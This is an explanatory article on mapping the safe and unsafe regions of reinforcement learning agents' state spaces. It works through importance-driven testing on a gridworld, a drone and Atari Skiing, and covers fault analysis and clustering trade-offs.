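# Mapping the safe and unsafe regions of a learned agent's state space

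## Safe regions, unsafe regions and how a verdict spreads

A learned agent is a program that acquires its behaviour through training instead of following rules that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents that act step by step, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself until the rewards are high. High rewards in training do not guarantee safe behaviour in every situation the agent may later meet, and its makers can test it in only a few of those situations. Testers can map where the agent fails by dividing the possible situations into regions, trying the agent in some of them, and extending each result to situations they never tried. Splitting situations into safe and unsafe ones is common in research on safe reinforcement learning, as *SafeAdapt* (2026) notes, but it is hard to justify the label on a situation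 that nobody tried.

### A robot, a floor and a hole

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room to reach a door. The floor has space for 100 square tiles, but three in a row are missing. This set-up resembles Frozen Lake, a small game about walking to a goal without falling into holes. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) lists Frozen Lake among the usual environments for testing such agents.

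A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a slow robot, the tile it stands on and the direction it faces may be enough, so 100 tiles and 4 directions give 400 states. If the robot has momentum, the state must also include its speed, because what happens next can depend on how fast it is moving. The state space is the set of all states. A policy is the learned rule that chooses the agent's action in each state, which here is to roll forward, turn left, turn right or wait.

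A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state after each action. For example, if the tiles beside the hole are wet and the robot slides into the hole with probability 0.02 each time it rolls over one, the MDP includes 0.02 as one of those probabilities.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, write a safety objective as a pair, a property φ and the minimum probability δ with which it must hold. The policy meets the objective from a given state if an agent that starts there and follows the policy satisfies φ with probability at least δ. Let φ be "never fall into the hole" and δ be 0.95. From a state where the policy takes the robot over two wet tiles, the chance of staying out of the hole is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, so the policy meets the objective. With three wet tiles, the chance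 drops to about 0.94, which is below δ. A state from which the tested policy misses the objective is a failure state, even if the robot gets across most of the time.

"Test" can refer to two different procedures. A tester can check which action the policy would take in a state and record it, or can put the robot in that state, let it run for a set number of steps and watch for an accident. In the second procedure, one run without an accident may be luck. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) gives a formula for how many times to repeat an action. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome whose probability is 10%, a tester needs 22 repetitions. For the 2% slide on the wet tile, the same formula gives 114.

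### Why testers do not simply try every state

Four hundred states are few enough to test one by one. If the robot can also move at six different speeds, there are 2,400. Adding a trolley that may stand on any of the hundred tiles raises the number to 240,000, and a second trolley raises it to 24 million. At twenty seconds a test, a single run from each would take about fifteen years. Real sensors make the problem harder because they deliver continuous readings, which nobody can list at all. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamTest* that agents that park cars, drive and walk have too many starting configurations to enumerate, and that one simulator run can last tens of seconds.

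Many testers therefore use search algorithms to find failures. If a search finds 300 falls, all of them may be the same mistake from slightly different starting points, so the count is a poor guide to where the robot is weak. For this reason, Xu and colleagues, like *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), sort runs by how they unfolded and count the groups. A list of failures also doesn't show what they have in common. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* objects that sampling can produce example failures without any high-level description of them.

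The robot may be safe in the parts of the floor with no recorded falls, or the search may never have gone there, and the list of falls doesn't show which. Pranger and colleagues criticise failure-hunting methods in general because they reveal unsafe behaviour but their passing tests provide no assurance. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that failures often come from structured regions and not from isolated states. If so, it is useful to find where in the state space the policy systematically fails, because engineers can then collect more training data there or keep the robot out.

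### Three things that "unsafe" can mean

"Unsafe" can have more than one meaning, even within a single paper. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) use "unsafe state" both for a state that violates the safety condition and for a state from which no policy is certain to avoid such a violation. For the robot, it helps to distinguish three cases.

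One is the accident itself: the robot is in the hole.

In a doomed state, the robot is still on the floor, but no policy could meet the safety objective. Robotics has long had a version of this idea. *Inevitable collision states* defines its title term as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall at 100 km/h, and works out how such a region grows. For a robot of unit mass whose brakes exert at most one unit of force, the distance needed to stop from speed *v* is *v*²/2, so the robot needs two tiles to stop from speed 2 and eight from speed 4. Doubling the speed therefore makes the doomed region in front of the hole four times as long. A map of the floor that leaves out speed gives each tile a single label, even though some tiles are doomed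 at speed 4 but not at speed 2.

The remaining case is a failure state from which a better policy would have met the objective. The robot takes the route over three wet tiles although a dry detour was open. Only this is a weakness of the agent. Write *p* for the tested policy's probability of staying safe from a state, and *m* for the highest probability that any policy could achieve from there:

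- failure state: *p* < δ
- doomed state: *m* < δ
- failure that the agent could have avoided: *p* < δ ≤ *m*

Doomed states are therefore also failure states, and a raw count of failure states can make a decent agent look bad. Tappler and colleagues see no point in testing an agent from a doomed state, because no action can prevent failure there and the result is not evidence of what the agent learned. They concentrate instead on boundary states, which are not yet doomed but from which some action can lead to a doomed state.

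Whether a state counts as doomed depends on the threshold. If the robot is rolling too fast to avoid crossing one wet tile, but can keep off all the others, its best achievable probability of staying safe is 0.98, so the state is doomed at a threshold of 0.99 but not at 0.95. Tappler and colleagues use a stricter test, calling a state bad only if every policy ends in an accident with probability 1. Telling a doomed state from an avoidable failure can also be hard in practice. A computer can calculate *m* for a small, complete MDP, but for moving robots in general, LaValle knows of no practical way to determine accurately which states lie in the region of inevitable collision.

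An avoidable failure state is not always where the agent makes its mistake. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall. The earlier states on the same run are also failure states, including one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner, perhaps correctly. They therefore look for a fault, which they define as a decision that can take the agent from a state where it could still stay safe to one where it no longer can. For the robot, the fault is speeding up towards the hole, some tiles before the edge.

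### What allows a verdict to spread

A verdict is the label "safe" or "unsafe" on a state or a region. An implied verdict is a label on a state that nobody tested. A test on one tile is evidence about that tile only, so an implied verdict always rests on a further assumption. Software testers faced this problem long before anyone applied it to learned agents. In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel calls this assumption a uniformity hypothesis, which holds that if the program passes on one member of a group of inputs, it passes on all of them. Gaudel advised always presenting a set of tests together with the hypotheses behind it.

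Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why such a hypothesis is awkward. A group is homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One test per homogeneous group is enough, but establishing that the groups are homogeneous amounts to proving the program right or wrong, and then the tests add nothing. A large group that is not homogeneous can hide a failure as well as the undivided space could. Anyone who maps an agent's failures works between these extremes, with groups that are probably or mostly homogeneous. There are several reasons to believe that they are, and these reasons can fail to hold in different ways.

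The intuitive way to spread a verdict is by similarity. If the robot turns away from the hole when it stands one tile off and faces north, it will probably do the same one tile further along. Pranger and colleagues rely on this when they use an algorithm to group similar states into clusters and test only part of each cluster. The inference assumes that similar states receive similar decisions and that similar decisions produce similar outcomes. The first assumption can fail because the learned rule switches from "turn" to "roll on" at some point, which may fall inside a cluster. The second can fail as well. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two states that differ by the smallest step a computer's arithmetic can represent, yet identical actions lead from one to the goal and from the other to failure. A floor is not a chaotic system, but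 a hole has a sharp edge, so a centimetre can determine whether a wheel lands in it.

Lin and colleagues use difficulty to choose which tests to run first. They also cite earlier evidence that an agent may pass a hard task and fail an easier one, so a robot's pass on a floor with five holes does not show that it will cope with a floor with one.

With a model of the environment, a tester can apply a result from one state to others that don't resemble it. If a test shows that the policy turns away from the hole at a certain corner tile, the result bears on every state that leads to that tile according to the MDP. The tester can also assume the worst possible action in every untested state. If the chance of staying safe still reaches the threshold, the verdict is "safe" whatever the agent would do in those states. Importance-driven testing, the method of Pranger and colleagues, works this way,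 and they say its guarantee holds "under the given model". If the wet tiles actually throw the robot into the hole with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02, the route over two of them has a 90% chance of success instead of 96%, and the verdict is wrong even though the calculations were correct.

When the policy is a neural network, a verifier program can sometimes prove a statement about a whole region. It takes a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within some margin of "hole directly ahead", and checks whether any of them makes the network output "roll forward". If none does, the proof covers every state in the region. The proved statement can still fall short of the safety people want, because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, proofs about single decisions ignore what follows from them. For example, a fast robot that brakes on the last tile obeys the rule "never accelerate at the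 edge" but still falls into the hole.

A smaller gap is that most such proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas a deployed network rounds them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a certificate false for image classifiers. In normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances too small to matter, but someone who tampers with the network's weights can cause them at ordinary distances.

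Using past frequencies requires the least knowledge of the agent or the floor. If the chance of a fall were 0.003 per crossing, a run of a thousand crossings without a fall would occur only about 5% of the time, so such a record is decent evidence that the true chance is lower, at least for crossings like the recorded ones. Hamlet and Taylor insist that only tests that mimic typical use can give confidence in daily performance, and a robot that has always started at the west door has no record for the east door. The agent must also stay the same. Xu and colleagues warn that records from training become outdated, because the finished agent may handle a configuration on which it once failed. Finally, a frequency is an average over many crossings, so a 99% success rate is compatible with one starting state from which the robot falls every time.

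### Two kinds of error

A false safe verdict is a "safe" label on a state where the agent is unsafe, and a false alarm is an "unsafe" label on a state where the agent is safe. Gaudel has terms for tests that avoid each error. Given their hypotheses, tests are valid if they let no incorrect program through, and unbiased if they reject no correct one.

Wrongly labeling a region safe is more dangerous than wrongly labeling it unsafe, both because a fall does more harm than a detour and because the error is harder to catch. People run more tests in regions they believe are dangerous, so they tend to discover their false alarms. A "safe" label gives them no reason to test again and encourages them to send the robot there, so they may learn of the mistake from an accident.

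A tester could avoid every false safe verdict by labelling the whole floor unsafe. Murray calls a certifier sound if it never certifies wrongly and vacuous if it certifies nothing, so a vacuous certifier is always sound. Pranger and colleagues use a cautious rule that labels a whole cluster unsafe after a single failed test. In a large cluster, the rule can spread that label to many states where the agent does well. It also gives no protection when the tests miss the unsafe state. If one state in a cluster of forty is unsafe and the tester picks ten at random, the rule labels the cluster safe three times in four.

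## A gridworld and a drone: bounding safety with few tests

A tester who has a complete model of the environment need not gamble on a cluster being uniform. In importance-driven testing, the verdicts spread through the model. Pranger and colleagues designed the method for a policy that the tester can query, which means checking the policy's action in a state without running the agent. The MDP supplies the consequences. (A variant for very large state spaces does run the agent, on a sample from each cluster, and loses the guarantee.)

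### How the estimates close in

Before the first query, the tester knows nothing about the policy, so every policy is still a candidate. A model checker, which is a program that calculates probabilities from an MDP, therefore works out two numbers for each state: the probability of staying safe if the agent chooses as well as possible everywhere, and the probability if it chooses as badly as possible everywhere. Let Pr(π, *s*, *n*) be the probability that an agent that starts in state *s* and follows policy π satisfies the safety property φ for *n* steps, where *n* may be infinite. Then:

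- optimistic estimate: opt(*s*, *n*) = the maximum of Pr(π, *s*, *n*) over all policies π
- pessimistic estimate: pes(*s*, *n*) = the minimum of Pr(π, *s*, *n*) over all policies π

The tested policy is one of the candidates, so its true probability *p* lies somewhere between the two. The rest of the method narrows the gap, in rounds:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Label a state safe if its pessimistic estimate is at least the threshold δ, and label it a failure state if its optimistic estimate is below δ. All other states stay undecided.
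3. Stop if the two estimates are closer than a chosen margin in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much the choice of action in each of them matters.
5. Query the policy in the top-ranked states.
6. Delete from the model every action that the policy did not choose in those states, and return to step 1.

(In their explanation of step 2, Pranger and colleagues also count a state as unsafe if its optimistic estimate equals δ. At a threshold of 1.0 that would fail every state, and their pseudocode has the strict inequality.)

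Each deletion rules out some candidate policies, so the optimistic estimate can only fall and the pessimistic one can only rise. The tester therefore never has to withdraw a label, and if testing stops early, the labels given so far are already proved. If the tester queries every state, only one policy is left and both estimates equal *p*. Pranger and colleagues use this to show that the procedure must end.

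The first round also identifies the doomed states. Nothing has been deleted yet, so the optimistic estimate equals *m*. Any state that fails before the first query is doomed, and for any state that fails later, the agent could have avoided the failure.

For the ranking in step 4, the model checker needs the best probability of staying safe that remains after a particular action *a*. With P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the probability that *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and the sum running over all possible next states *s*′:

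- value of an action: opt(*s*, *a*, *n*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × opt(*s*′, *n* − 1)
- importance rank: rank(*s*, *n*) = the largest difference opt(*s*, *a*, *n*) − opt(*s*, *a*′, *n*) between any two actions *a* and *a*′

If a state has a rank of 0.4, one bad decision there can lower the agent's chance of staying safe by 40 percentage points, even if it acts perfectly from then on.

### Two states worked through

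Let the threshold be 0.85. In state s1 the agent can go right, which takes it to the goal, or left, which takes it to state s2. In s2 it can go forward, which is safe with probability 0.9, or sidestep, which is safe with probability 0.5.

At the start, the best choice in s2 gives 0.9 and the worst gives 0.5. The best choice in s1 gives 1, and the worst is to go left and then sidestep, which gives 0.5. In each state, 0.85 lies between the two estimates, so both states are undecided. The rank of s2 is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The rank of s1 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because an agent that goes left can still go forward afterwards. The tester therefore queries s2 first.

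| | Estimates for s1 | Rank of s1 | Estimates for s2 | Rank of s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| If the agent goes forward in s2 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| If the agent sidesteps in s2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the agent goes forward, s2 is safe. Then s1 is also safe, although nobody has queried it, because even an agent that goes left there has a 0.9 chance of staying safe.

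If the agent sidesteps, s2 is a failure state, and the decision in s1 matters more because going left leads to s2, where the agent is now known to fail. The rank of s1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the tester queries it next. If the agent goes left, s1 is also a failure state, and the unsafe region grows one step backwards. If it goes right, the region ends at s2. Pranger and colleagues suggest using this process for debugging, since the region around a hazard grows until it contains every state from which the agent goes on to fail.

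### Why a state of rank zero needs no query

In a state of rank zero, every action preserves the best attainable probability of staying safe. Pranger and colleagues skip states with ranks close to zero in their gridworld test, but they don't prove that a tester can safely leave them out. The following argument uses only their definitions but is not in their paper.

Suppose every state in the model has rank zero, and call the best attainable probability of staying safe from a state its value. Whatever the agent does, the average value of the next state equals the value of the current one, so the average after any number of steps still equals the starting state's value. A state where the agent has had an accident has value 0, and no state has a value above 1, so the probability that the agent is still safe is at least this average. Even the worst policy therefore achieves the best attainable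 probability of staying safe. The two estimates coincide, so every state can be classified without another query.

The argument holds only if every state the agent can reach has rank zero, but ranks can change between rounds. If we add a state s0 to the example, with one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to s1, its rank is zero at first because the best attainable probability in s1 is 1. If the agent turns out to sidestep in s2 and go left in s1, the rank of s0 rises to 0.5. The method therefore has to recompute the ranks in every round.

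A small rank still allows some loss of safety. If no rank exceeds 0.001, the agent can lose at most 0.001 of its safety per step, so at most 0.05 over fifty steps, but over an unlimited run the losses have no useful bound. Skipping states with small ranks can leave states undecided, but it cannot produce a wrong label, because the labels depend on the estimates and not on the ranks.

The argument also works only when the goal is to avoid something. If a robot must eventually reach a door and has unlimited time, turning on the spot never lowers its best attainable chance of success, so the decision to turn doesn't affect the rank, even though a robot that turns forever never arrives. A robot that only has to stay safe can go round in circles forever without failing. Jain and colleagues had to deal with the same cycles when calculating which states are safe. The cycles give the equations more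 than one solution, and the calculation converges to the right one if it starts by assuming no danger anywhere.

### 196 states and 33 queries

The first experiment uses a 7 × 7 grid in Minigrid, a collection of small environments for training agents. The agent can face four ways in each cell, which makes 196 states. It must reach a green goal tile without touching lava, which is surrounded by slippery tiles. When the agent tries to move forward from a slippery tile, it succeeds with probability 3/9. It slides to the tile on its left or right with probability 1/9 each, and to the tile diagonally ahead on either side with probability 2/9 each. The safety objective is to stay out of the lava forever with probability 1.0.

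Pranger and colleagues trained two policies for 500,000 steps each, the first from a fixed starting state and the second from random ones. Their method queried up to ten states per round. For the first policy, it classified all 196 states after five rounds and 33 queries, finding 145 safe and 51 failing, so at least 163 of the results were inferred without a query. The 51 failing states include any doomed ones.

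A few queries can be enough because the grid's rules always let the agent idle, and idling never puts it in the lava. Before any query, a state therefore has a positive rank only if a single move from it can end in the lava. If the queries show that the agent makes no such move from a state, the states further out need no query on that state's account. If the agent does make such a move, the state fails and the next round of queries covers states one step further out.

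The second policy took a single round and was safe in every state where safety was possible. This is probably because it trained from random starts, while the first agent may have seen little of the grid away from its usual route. But the difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one policy of each kind.

Neither result means the agent does its task well, because an agent that idles forever would pass this safety test from every state outside the lava.

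Pranger and colleagues compared the method with two baselines. The first keeps the model and both estimates but queries states in random order. On average, it had to query almost the whole grid to settle every state, and it took 25.62 seconds, against 12.29 with the ranking. The second has no model and runs the agent for ten steps from random states, reporting any accident. It found only a few of the failing states.

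The map is small enough to read at a glance. Pranger and colleagues draw each cell as four triangles, one for each direction, and color them green for safe, red for failing and blue for undecided. The unsafe region appears as a red patch that grows from round to round.

The same method can test an agent's performance if expected reward replaces the probability of staying safe. In a model of part of Barcelona with 426 states, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The queries concentrated on the crossings and revealed several where one policy took a turn that made the agent arrive too late. Random runs with a budget of 2,000 queries found about 13 failing states on average. The ranking cut the time for this policy from 36.79 to 24.70 seconds. For a second policy, which behaved optimally everywhere, testing took about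 9.84 seconds with or without the ranking.

### The drone

In the second safety experiment, a drone has to fly to a goal while the wind pushes it about. It must avoid buildings and stay within the permitted space with probability at least 0.95. The model has 25,517 states. Instead of training policies, Pranger and colleagues used ones that Badings and colleagues had computed for drone navigation and designed to be safe. The results are therefore a severe test of the method's ability to find failures, but they provide little evidence about how learned agents fail.

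There was one policy for each of five noise levels, where more noise means a less predictable wind. The times are averages.

| Noise level | Avoidable failure states | Time with ranked queries | Time with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

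Up to a noise level of 0.5, the policies were safe wherever safety was possible. The 775 avoidable failures at a noise level of 1.0 make up about 3% of the model's states. The ranking made the work about seven times faster at the two lowest noise levels but less than twice as fast at the highest.

In random runs without the model, with a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per run, Pranger and colleagues found on average 613 failed tests at noise level 0.75 and 1,120 at 1.0. The 613 counts failed runs, so it isn't directly comparable to the 15 avoidable failure states. If every run uses three queries, the budget allows about 16,700 runs, and only about ten of them would start in one of those 15 states. Nearly all of the 613 failures must have started in doomed states, or in states that meet the threshold but where the drone was unlucky, since a threshold of 0.95 allows one accident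 in twenty. Without a model, a tester can't tell these cases apart.

The reported times also make it unclear how much a tester gains by making so few queries. At the lowest noise level, Pranger and colleagues report a total of about 270 seconds, of which the estimates took 74 and the queries took 0.02. With queries this fast, a tester could query all 25,517 states and then calculate *p* for each of them in one pass. Pranger and colleagues do not time this alternative, and their random-order baseline can't stand in for it because it recomputes the estimates after every batch of 500 queries. Making fewer queries helps when each one takes a lot of time or effort, for example because someone has to put a physical robot into the state first.

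A list of 25,517 verdicts is too long for anyone to take in. For the drone, Pranger and colleagues give counts of safe and failing states, which are enough to compare policies but do not describe in words where the drone is weak.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the model is correct, the method never labels unsafe behaviour "safe". As with the wet tiles, though, a wrong probability in the model can make a verdict false, and because the method infers some verdicts from others, one error can make several false. If going forward in s2 is really safe with probability 0.84 and not 0.9, the "safe" label on s2 is false, and so is the implied one on s1 if the agent goes left there.

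The gridworld result depends less on the model's exact probabilities than the drone result does. At a threshold of 1.0, a move fails whether it leads to lava one time in nine or every time, so the exact probabilities don't matter as long as the model lists every possible outcome, but they do matter at a threshold of 0.95.

A gridworld's rules supply these probabilities, but in most environments a tester would have to estimate them from data. Pranger and colleagues leave the learning of models to future work. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how difficult this can be, in experiments that use learned models to block dangerous actions during training. An opponent that moved at random took more data to model than static obstacles did, and one cautious estimation method needed so much data that its estimates sometimes never became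 precise enough. In an aircraft environment, the cautious estimates did not lead to safer policies.

The model must also be finite. A drone's position is continuous, so a model with 25,517 states has to treat many real positions as the same state. A proof about the model applies to the real drone only if that simplification is sound.

Pranger and colleagues note that their method is restricted to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. Step 6 depends on this restriction. Suppose the agent in s2 goes forward 70% of the time and sidesteps 30% of the time. A single query will probably return "forward", and the tester then deletes "sidestep" and labels the state safe at 0.9. The true probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which is below the threshold. An agent with a memory causes a similar problem, because it may go forward on its first visit and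 sidestep on its second. A tester can fix this by including the memory's contents in the state, but the model becomes much larger.

### Is the order of the queries optimal?

Pranger and colleagues list "optimal test-case selection" among the method's benefits, meaning that it always queries the policy where decisions are most critical for safety. That is true if "critical" means "high rank". Their only theorem is that the procedure ends, and they do not prove that it uses the fewest possible queries.

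The highest-ranked query may not change any label. If the threshold in the two-state example rises to 0.95, s2 is doomed, because even going forward gives only 0.9, and it gets its label before the first query. Only s1 is undecided, and one query there would settle it, because going right is safe and going left is not. But the formula for the rank does not contain the threshold, so s2 still has rank 0.4 and s1 still has rank 0.1. A tester who queries one state at a time therefore starts with s2, where the answer cannot change any label. That query may be useful to someone who wants to know the probabilities themselves, but it does not help map safe and unsafe states. The experiments show that ranked queries beat random ones, in some cases by a wide margin, but they don't compare the ranking with other sensible orders, such as querying only undecided states.

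A high-stakes state is also not necessarily one where the agent is likely to make a mistake. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), an earlier paper by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, ranks an agent's decisions without needing a model. They ran an agent many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaced its action with a default one, such as repeating the previous action. A state ranks high if runs tend to fail when the default replaces the agent's choice there. In Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the pole is near the centre most of the time, but the top-ranked states are those where it is about to fall.

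To check the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept only the agent's top-ranked decisions and used the default everywhere else. In Cart Pole, the agent's choices in 31% of the states were enough to recover 90% of its original performance, against 65% with a random ranking. In six of the Atari games they tried, the simplified agent never reached 90%. The method ranks only the states that turn up in the runs and gives all others the lowest score, whereas importance-driven testing ranks every state in its model.

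Pouget and colleagues then compared a good Cart Pole policy with a poor one. The two chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked 10% of states, and most of their disagreements were in lower-ranked states. Even a badly trained agent may have learned the decisions that matter most. This was a small experiment about reward in one simple game, so it is weak evidence about safety. Still, a tester with a small budget who wants to find failures, rather than prove there are none, might do better to query states where the agent is likely to go wrong. A proof has to rule out mistakes however unlikely they are.

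### Finding the decision that lost safety

If the agent goes left in s1 and sidesteps in s2, both states fail, but the agent may have made only one mistake. Researchers in AI planning have developed a way to find it. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) looked for bugs in learned policies, meaning states from which a policy does worse than it could. Jain and colleagues applied the idea to safety and also searched for faults, the decisions after which safety is no longer certain.

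They begin by producing runs that end in a violation. When an action has several possible outcomes, their program favours the ones that look closest to a violation, since a decent policy rarely fails if outcomes are left to chance. They then work backwards from the violation one state at a time. For each state, a search algorithm called TarjanSafe looks for another policy that is certain to stay safe from there. It tries the available actions in turn, follows all their possible outcomes, and accepts a loop as safe if it never reaches a forbidden state. The agent's decision in a state is a fault if a safe policy exists from that state but not from one of the decision's possible outcomes. Working backwards lets the program reuse its results for later states.

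Using TarjanSafe, Jain and colleagues found at least one fault in 86% of the bad runs, and in almost all cases only one. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues explain in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that a bad run contains no fault if it starts in a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. Some of the other 14% may be runs of this kind, and in others the search may have run out of time or memory.

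Fault analysis ignores probabilities and requires safety to be certain. Neither action in s2 is certain to be safe, so the fault is going left in s1. If the threshold is instead a 0.85 probability of staying safe, going left is acceptable, because the agent can still achieve 0.9 afterwards, and the fault is the sidestep. Cascioli and colleagues describe this threshold version but leave the analysis to future work.

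Their own contribution is a way to repair the faults. They worked with tree ensembles, policies that add up the outputs of several decision trees. Each tree sorts a state by simple tests until it reaches a leaf, so one leaf covers a whole region of states. They changed the numbers in the leaves as little as possible while forcing a different decision in every fault state. In one benchmark, a truck carries packages along a line and must not drive off the end. The original policy was unsafe from every starting state examined. After they repaired 11,349 faults, it was unsafe from 1.2% of those starting states. When they instead blocked the bad decision only in the exact states listed, it was still unsafe from 95.3%. The listed faults evidently had many unlisted neighbours with the same mistake, which supports the idea that failures lie in regions. Tree ensembles may exaggerate the effect, because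 they treat all states that reach the same leaves alike.

Making a policy safer sometimes made it less likely to reach its goal. In one version of a block-stacking task, the repaired policy reached its goal in 37% of runs, down from 92%, because it had begun to loop.

Fault analysis can handle far larger state spaces than a method that computes estimates for every state. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, studied its core calculation, which is deciding whether a state is safe. They show that TarjanSafe can be extremely slow in unfavourable cases. On one family of problems with 2*d* + 2 states, it has to follow 2 to the power *d* paths, which is about a million billion for 102 states. Their replacement avoids this exponential growth and is about as fast as TarjanSafe on ordinary problems, usually taking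 less than a second per state.

They also considered growing the unsafe region backwards from the forbidden states, much as importance-driven testing does around a hazard. This method is the fastest in the worst case, with a running time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, but it ran out of memory when they tried it. Their problems have up to 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, and the program could not even list the forbidden states. Importance-driven testing would also run out of memory, because it stores two estimates for every state. Fault analysis avoids this problem by examining only what can happen from the states on one bad run, so it cannot show whether the parts of the state space that no bad run has visited are safe.

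## Atari Skiing: testing one fifth of each cluster

Pranger and colleagues ran their largest experiment on the Atari 2600 game Skiing. Their model of the game has about 2.2 million states, roughly 86 times as many as the drone model. They can still calculate the optimistic and pessimistic estimates for every state, but testing the agent in every state where its decision matters takes a lot of computation. So they group similar states into clusters, test one fifth of each cluster and give the whole cluster a single verdict.

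### How the clustered version works

Each round begins as before, with the estimates and the importance ranks. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Keep only the states whose rank exceeds a cut-off, which was 0.8 for Skiing.
2. Sort those states into clusters by their features and their rank.
3. Pick 20% of the states in each cluster at random, and run the agent from each of them for a set number of steps.
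4. If any of these runs ends in an accident, label every state in the cluster unsafe. Otherwise label every state in it safe.
5. Turn all the cluster's states into end points of the model, where a run stops. End points in an unsafe cluster count as accidents.
6. Recompute the estimates and start the next round.

The tester now observes the consequences of the agent's decisions in a few states and assumes them for the rest, instead of taking them from the model.

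For step 2, Pranger and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm that divides states into *k* groups. *BlackBoxToBlueprint* (2025) defines its aim as minimising the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared distances between each state and the centre of its cluster. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The tester has to choose *k*. For Skiing, Pranger and colleagues chose values that gave an average of 25, 50, 100 or 150 states per cluster.

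A state in their model consists of the skier's horizontal and vertical position, the tilt of the skis on a scale from 1 to 8, and a speed from 0 to 5. K-means compares only distances between these numbers, so their units affect the clusters. Pranger and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, moving the skier two units sideways counts as much as turning the skis by two steps, although the turn may determine whether the skier is heading for a tree. The rank would have almost no effect, because every state kept in step 1 has a rank between 0.8 and 1. Two such states differ by at most 0.04 in squared rank distance, whereas a single unit of position adds 1.

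The cut-off in step 1 may do more than the clustering to separate unlike states. If the game has no randomness, the best attainable probability of staying safe is either 0 or 1 in every state, and so is every rank. A state where no action can save the skier then has rank 0, so the cut-off keeps it out of the clusters. In every remaining state, some action avoids a collision and another does not. A cluster of these states can still mix ones where the agent chooses well with ones where it chooses badly.

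### What the Skiing experiment found

The player steers a skier downhill and tries to pass through all the gates in the shortest time. According to the rules in *OCAtari* (2023), a missed gate adds five seconds, and a skier who hits a tree or a gate gets up and carries on, so a collision loses time but does not end the game. Pranger and colleagues were stricter, requiring the agent to avoid trees and poles with probability 1.0 over a horizon of 200 steps. They tested a policy that E. Beeching had trained and published. If that training rewarded only the game's score, some of the failures in the test may be collisions that the training penalized only slightly.

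The agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle, and Pranger and colleagues conclude that it had robustly learned to avoid them. Their printed maps cover five of the 48 combinations of tilt and speed and show implied verdicts in darker colours than tested ones. If one in a hundred states on open snow were unsafe, a thousand tests there would find about ten of them, so the absence of such failures from the maps is decent evidence that they are rare, but much weaker evidence that any particular untested state is safe.

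Clustering reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, with the best result at an average cluster size of 25. This factor follows from testing only 20% of the states in each cluster. Random groups of states would give the same reduction, so it doesn't indicate whether the clusters are any good.

Larger clusters reduced the number of tests by less. When one failure marks 150 states as unsafe instead of 25, the unsafe region on the map extends further beyond the real one. The states that lead into the enlarged region then rise in rank, and the next round tests them. With all four cluster sizes, the method still needed fewer tests than it did without clustering. Pranger and colleagues did not check the trend statistically because, as they described it, it was clear and expected.

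The saving in time was smaller than the saving in tests. They report one set of times for the clustered version and one for the unclustered version, both without the time for drawing the results:

| | Total | Computing the estimates | Running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clusters | 127 min | 59 min | 35.9 min |
| With clusters | 86 min | 40 min | 8.5 min |

Running the agent took about a quarter as long, but the whole procedure took about two thirds as long, because the estimates and other steps account for most of the time. Testing would take a larger share of the time on a physical robot, where each test may take minutes and need a person to set it up.

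Pranger and colleagues count the tests that passed and failed, and the implied verdicts of each kind, but they do not measure how many implied verdicts are wrong. Their totals of safe and unsafe states for each cluster size don't show this either, because false alarms and false safe verdicts cancel out in the totals. A better check would have been to compare the clustered map state by state with the map from their unclustered run, which covered the same policy and model. This would have shown both kinds of error. A check that requires less computation is to draw untested "safe" states at random and run the agent from them. If 300 such runs all ended without a collision, the share of false safe verdicts would probably be below 1%, provided that runs from the same state always have the same outcome.

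### What a sample of one fifth misses

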